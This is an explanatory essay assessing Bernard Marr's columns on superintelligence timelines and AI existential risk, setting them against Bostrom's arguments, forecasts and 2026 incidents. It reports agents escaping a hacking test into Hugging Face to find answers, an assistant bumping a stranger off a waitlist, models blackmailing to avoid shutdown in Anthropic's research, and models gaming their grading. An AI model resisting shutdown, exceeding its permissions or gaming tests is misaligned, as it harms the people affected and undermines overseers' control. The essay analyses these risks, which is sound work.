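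The two columns disagree less when their hedges are taken into account. In July Marr doubted that anyone would clear the remaining hurdles soon, but he also wrote that it was "probably foolish" to think of them as insurmountable. His phrase "likely inevitable" is also weaker than "inevitable". Someone who thought superintelligence had an 80% chance of arriving, with no deadline, could sincerely write both sentences. On this reading, Marr believed much the same thing all year and changed his emphasis to suit first a column about hype and then one about wonder.

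His choice of word still matters, because if superintelligence is only a possibility, people can ask whether to build it. In November Marr sets that question aside, writing that the key lies in how people prepare and "not in whether we develop ASI". He gives no argument for this, and it doesn't follow from his forecast. Superintelligence could be likely because companies keep choosing to develop it, and they could choose not to.

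Over a longer period, his view does seem to have changed. In the Bostrom interview, from 2021 or earlier, Marr complained of "overhype" about a "hypothetical future point" when AI would match people's general ability to learn and plan. By July 2024 he wanted readers to treat the singularity as "a very real possibility". In September 2026 he asked in a headline whether it had already arrived.

### What has happened since

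The blurb on Marr's site for *What Happens When AI Learns To Improve Itself?* says AI's most dramatic leap could come when humans are "no longer doing all of the improving". This condition is less demanding than the one he described in July 2024, when he wrote about AI designing smarter AI with no human input. The blurb doesn't say when the leap might come.

AI companies had already met the lower standard. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages. Until 2023 its staff wrote the code themselves. They then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later agents began to edit whole files. Now agents run code and hand hours of work to other agents. The last stage, in which agents build and train new models themselves, is dated "20XX?". Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports the company's view that this might come sooner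 than people expect.

Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, is more definite. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) reluctantly estimates at least a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He has a stake in a company that benefits when people believe its technology is about to take off, and Marr warned about this kind of source in 2026.

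METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, independently measures the length of tasks they can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They call this the model's time horizon. It was about an hour in March 2025, when METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic writes that AI models are improving at an accelerating rate, so the seven-month figure probably understates the current pace.

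These results are strong evidence about the sort of work that goes into building AI, but weaker evidence about other work. Most employers would want a model that succeeds more than half the time.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes one way AI could speed up its own development. In it, a leading company uses AI to automate its own research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and superintelligence exists by the end of 2027. A scenario like this doesn't show how likely that outcome is. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, and that AI is already speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop. The 2027 date is the early end of a range rather than a best guess.

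The experts Ford questioned in 2018 were far more cautious, and he asked them only about AGI. In the list Packt publishes, the next guesses after Kurzweil's 2029 are 2036 and 2038.

They answered four years before ChatGPT came out, and some of them might give earlier dates now. Even so, *AI 2027* places superintelligence, which is harder to build than AGI, before the earliest of their guesses. The main dispute is over how quickly skill at AI research would turn into skill at everything else. METR's data can't settle that, because most of its tasks are in software, where models have improved fastest.

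Marr's "within our lifetimes" could mean 2027 or 2038, but not Brooks's 2200. His doubt in July 2024 that the hurdles would be overcome "any time soon" now looks weaker, at least for AI research. Kurzweil's 2029 was the earliest date in that column, and Brooks dismissed it as nonsense, but *AI 2027* puts superintelligence even earlier.

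## Whether AI threatens human existence: the experts and arguments he relays

### Musk, Hawking and Gates

In December 2014 Marr asked what would happen once computers were smarter than humans and could act on their own. He summarized the view of Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and the physicist Stephen Hawking as "nothing good". Both had said in interviews that the results could be disastrous unless people found a way to control AI. Marr quotes neither of them and doesn't explain how a machine would do the damage. He gives readers who want to be "completely freaked out" a link to someone else's article.

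Musk's 2014 warning was more vivid than Marr's summary suggests. Leaf (2017), in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*, recalls Musk suggesting at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI might be humanity's "biggest existential threat". Musk compared building it to summoning a demon, as in the stories where a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon.

Marr then writes that if companies keep handing work to machines and nobody improves education and training, people may not need a "fanciful all-knowing computer" to destroy them, because they will have done it themselves. But he does not explain how job losses could lead to extinction. A country with 40% unemployment, however miserable, could still recover. His comparison works only because "destroy" can mean either economic ruin or extinction.

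The six-risks column, from about 2018, adds Microsoft cofounder Bill Gates. In Marr's summary, Gates sees reason for caution but thinks the good can outweigh the bad if people manage AI properly. Marr thinks Musk and Hawking were worried about AI in roles where safety depends on it, such as running a power grid, because the system could go rogue or an enemy could hack it. This doesn't fit the comment he has just quoted from Musk, who says he is not referring to narrow AI, because a program that runs a power grid is narrow AI.

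In the same comment, Musk warned of something "seriously dangerous" within "10 years at most", a period that ended in November 2024. Benson (2014) reported the comment for the news agency UPI in *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us* and thought Musk had made it public by accident.

Whether Musk was wrong depends on what he meant by "seriously dangerous", and Marr leaves out the lines that best clarify this. *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a forum post, has a longer version of the comment, which had by then disappeared from the website Edge. In it, Musk added that the leading AI companies believed they could control "digital superintelligences" and stop bad ones from "escaping into the Internet". Nothing like that had happened by November 2024. Strictly, Musk said only that the risk lay within those years, and a risk can be real without coming true, but most readers would take "at most" as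 a deadline, which has passed.

### Bostrom's biggest threat and Marr's nearer one

Marr got a fuller account of the danger from Nick Bostrom than from Musk or Hawking. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom had compared people developing AI to children playing with a bomb. He told Marr that humanity had "grown stronger faster than we've grown wiser". He said the biggest threat was a longer-term one, that people would introduce something superintelligent and fail to align it with human values and intentions. He called alignment a big technical problem and expected researchers to work out how to make AI capable before they worked out how to make it safe. If he is right, there will be a period when people can build a superintelligence but can't control it.

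Marr himself thinks the "more imminent threat" comes from what people already do with AI. He lists job losses, weak regulation, terrorism, manipulation and bias, surveillance, and deepfakes. He and Bostrom could both be right, since the biggest threat needn't be the nearest one, but they disagree more than Marr suggests. Bostrom calls himself a "frightful optimist" and thinks the near-term effects of AI are "overwhelmingly positive", but he considers the long term an open question. Marr sees most of the dangers in the near term and complains of hype about the long term.

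Marr also blurs Bostrom's advice to have "done our homework" before superintelligence arrives. For Bostrom, that homework includes developing control methods that still work as AI becomes more capable. Marr puts the advice under political, legal and social consequences, then calls for governments and businesses to write rules. Rules could require companies to use a control method, but someone would still have to invent one.

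### The car and the cure for cancer

Marr relies mostly on two examples to argue that misalignment is a risk. The first, from the six-risks column, is the car whose passenger asks to reach the airport as quickly as possible. The second, from his November 2024 column, is a superintelligence told to eliminate cancer. It might conclude that the most efficient method is to eliminate all biological life, since nothing would be left to get cancer.

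The airport example almost certainly isn't Marr's own. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier explainer from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, describes an "obedient intelligent car" that gets its passenger to the airport "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". In both versions, the car does literally what the passenger asked. Marr replaces the vomit with a trail of accidents, which is arguably an improvement because the people who get hurt never gave the order. But the institute goes straight on to a superintelligent system, so its readers can see how the same fault might grow. Marr goes on to discrimination by insurers and employers, and didn't give the cancer example until about six years later.

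Put together, the two examples give an argument with four premises:

1. People state a goal in a few words and leave out most of what they care about, such as the rules of the road or the survival of the patients.
2. The machine pursues the goal as stated, whatever people meant by it.
3. A more capable machine can find more ways to reach the goal, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.
4. Some of those ways are catastrophic, and a superintelligence could carry them out before anyone stopped it.

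It follows that a superintelligence could kill everyone without any ill will. The car example illustrates the first two premises well but the others poorly, because a car that drives dangerously runs out of fuel or is stopped by a roadblock. The cancer example shows how large the harm could be.

Marr's explanation of the cancer example is weaker than the example. He writes that the machine's superior intelligence might follow a logic that people "can't foresee or understand". But the logic here is easy to follow, since dead people don't get cancer. The problem is that the machine's goal leaves out nearly everything that matters.

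He also suggests that the danger arises "without proper constraints", which makes it sound as though adding a few would fix the problem. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of Bostrom's book, gives an example that shows why this is hard. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI instructed to keep people "safe and happy". It might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips, a horrific outcome even though the instruction already rules out killing people.

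### What Bostrom's argument has that Marr's lacks

Marr never addresses the obvious objection to the cancer example, that someone would switch the machine off. Bostrom responds to it with two claims that Brundage explains.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. In principle, a machine as clever as Einstein could have the sole goal of counting the blades of grass in a yard. So a superintelligence would not necessarily be kind just because it is intelligent.

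The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, keeping the same final goal, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. A machine meant to end cancer can't do so if someone switches it off, and probably won't if someone changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent both. More computers and money would also help it. None of this requires a fear of death or a survival instinct, and the same reasoning applies to a machine that counts grass.

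These claims fill the gap in Marr's fourth premise, but only if the machine is powerful enough to win. Bostrom argued that one AI project might get far enough ahead of the others to achieve its goals worldwide. The economist Robin Hanson makes what is probably the most important objection. In the passage Brundage quotes, Hanson argues that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks by using many good parts. He argues that there is no one place to improve it, so he sees no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. If he is right, a machine with a terrible plan for curing cancer would face rivals about as capable as itself, and their owners would have good reason to stop it.

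Hanson's objection is a reason to think a takeover by one machine is less likely, but it depends on the rival machines siding with people. Copies of the same model have the same faults, and companies that train their models in similar ways may produce models with similar faults.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio raised a different doubt in 2015, suggesting that AI research might hit a wall as problems became exponentially more complex. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Marr mentions in May 2026 that Bengio later signed the 2023 petition for a pause in AI development. Bengio could have signed it while still thinking that research might hit a wall, but he evidently no longer thought the matter could wait.

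Marr's second premise has aged worst. A current language model asked for the fastest way to the airport will give advice about traffic, because it has learned from a vast amount of text what people mean by such a request. Bostrom's supporters can answer that understanding what people want is different from acting on it. The orthogonality thesis would predict this difference, and researchers can test for it.

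### Last on the list

In June 2023 Marr put existential risks last in a list of 15 AI risks, three places below the loss of human connection. In two short paragraphs, he writes that AGI might not share human values or priorities and that the consequences could be catastrophic. He discusses the open letter calling for a pause under a different heading, the AI arms race. He quotes its phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity", but quotes at greater length a hopeful passage about enjoying an "AI summer".

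In August 2025 Marr again lists the danger last, this time of seven, and calls it "perhaps fanciful" but not something anyone can ignore. He also says it seems more distant than some of the others, which suggests that he thought it less pressing. Last place doesn't always mean least important to him, though. In May 2026 he says he has saved a "particularly insidious" risk for last, which is that those who control AI could gain extraordinary power over everyone else.

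The 2025 entry also confuses malicious AI with misaligned AI. Marr finds it hard to see how anyone would get from ChatGPT to machines "intent or even capable of maliciously harming us". In the next sentence he describes "runaway AI" that develops by itself in ways that may not suit people's interests, which is a misalignment problem and doesn't require malice. He had made the same point nine months earlier, when he explained that the machine in the cancer example would not be malevolent, so the difficulty of imagining a malicious ChatGPT is not reassuring.

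By May 2026, Marr takes loss of control more seriously, though he still thinks the most pressing risks are "more grounded in the here and now", and he puts cyberattacks first. He reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks AI might be one or two years from building its own successors. Marr adds that AI's potential to cause harm by acting against human interests is unprecedented.

He then claims that "the people building AI think they should stop, but can't", because their competitors would carry on. His evidence is the 2023 petition, which most of the leading companies ignored. The claim gained some support a few months later. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), the industry's most powerful executives issued a series of statements in September that warned of a grave threat and called for a slowdown, which is still much less than stopping.

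### The safeguards he proposes

Marr nearly always follows a danger with something people could do about it. His proposals, by column, are:

- About 2018: a public debate, starting now, on how to develop AI well while minimising its destructive potential.
- June 2023: safety research, shared ethical guidelines and transparency about AGI development. For unexpected behaviour in general, he adds testing, validation and monitoring, and for security threats, international rules.
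- November 2024: investment in safety research, ethical frameworks and international cooperation.
- August 2025: safeguards, governance frameworks and ethical guidelines.
- May 2026: workplaces and societies in which people can use AI safely, users who learn to protect themselves and others, and legal limits. He agrees with Amodei that companies should act voluntarily and that governments should also restrict everyone. His example of good practice is Project Glasswing, an effort led by Anthropic to find out how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to AI cyberattacks.

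Few of these are specific enough for anyone to tell whether they have happened. Marr doesn't say what a company should do when a model fails a safety test, or which countries should agree to what. To be fair, Brundage made a similar complaint about the later chapters of Bostrom's book, which he thought offered few concrete proposals for society.

Marr also changes his mind about who should manage AI's risks. In 2023 he gave the job of reducing existential risk to the AI research community. In 2026 he writes that managing the risks "isn't a challenge for technology or technologists", and that expecting AI engineers to solve the problem would be a disastrous mistake. This is reasonable for cybercrime and job losses, where laws and habits matter a great deal. It is bad advice for alignment, because workplace culture can't make a superintelligence share human values if nobody knows how to build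 one that does.

### The incidents and warnings of 2026

Marr's most concrete safeguard is testing, and the best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened during tests. In July, while OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could hack, hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Cyber Magazine (2026) explains that the agents were looking for the answers to the test instead of working them out. Hugging Face took three days to discover and remove them. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and reported three incidents, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

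This is fairly close to Marr's car, because the agents pursued their goal by a route their developers had not meant to allow. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes a smaller case from ordinary life. In August a man asked his AI assistant to book a gym class. It booked classes weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow and removed another person from a waiting list to move him up a place.

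Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told PBS that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions don't explicitly set out. By that definition, an agent can go rogue without ill will, as Marr's car does.

People disagree about how much these incidents show. 80,000 Hours, which has long urged people to work on AI risk, writes that events now support arguments that were once theoretical. Science News Explores' *Uh oh! AI agents broke free and went on a hacking spree* gives a calmer account of the incidents at the two companies. The agents had instructions to hack, some safeguards were off, and the companies could have shut them down at any time, though nobody was watching closely. In the same article, the cybersecurity expert Nathan Hamiel says that a story about a powerful model escaping is good publicity for the company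 that made it. In Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls the story of rogue machines a distraction from the real problem.

Together, the incidents are good evidence that capable models will sometimes do harmful things to reach a goal. They are much weaker evidence for the rest of Bostrom's argument, because the agents did not have to defeat anyone trying hard to stop them.

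In May 2026, Marr mentioned reports of agents "blackmailing humans" who threatened to shut them down. He lists this beside agents that destroyed businesses by deleting their code, so a reader could easily assume that both happened in real companies. The well-known blackmail results come from Anthropic's research of June 2025, which used invented and highly improbable scenarios. They suggest that a model can behave as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, but they don't measure how often one would do so in an office. Marr's site also advertises a column called *Can AI Really Blackmail Or Hack You?*, apparently from later in 2026, for people scared by how powerful AI is becoming.

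Many of the warnings now come from people who build AI. According to 80,000 Hours, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Shane Legg, published an open letter a week after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. They asked the US government to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI on human feedback, has warned of an AI takeover. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, has said publicly since 2023 that AI may become more intelligent than people and escape their control.

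Musk is famous, but his ten-year deadline passed uneventfully. Christiano and Hinton, however, helped create the methods they worry about, and Christiano describes a mechanism that Marr's columns leave out. In Marr's examples, the fault lies in a badly worded order. Christiano worries that training can reward models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, so a model may learn to game the grading. A passenger could word the request to the car perfectly and still be in danger, because training would already have introduced the fault.
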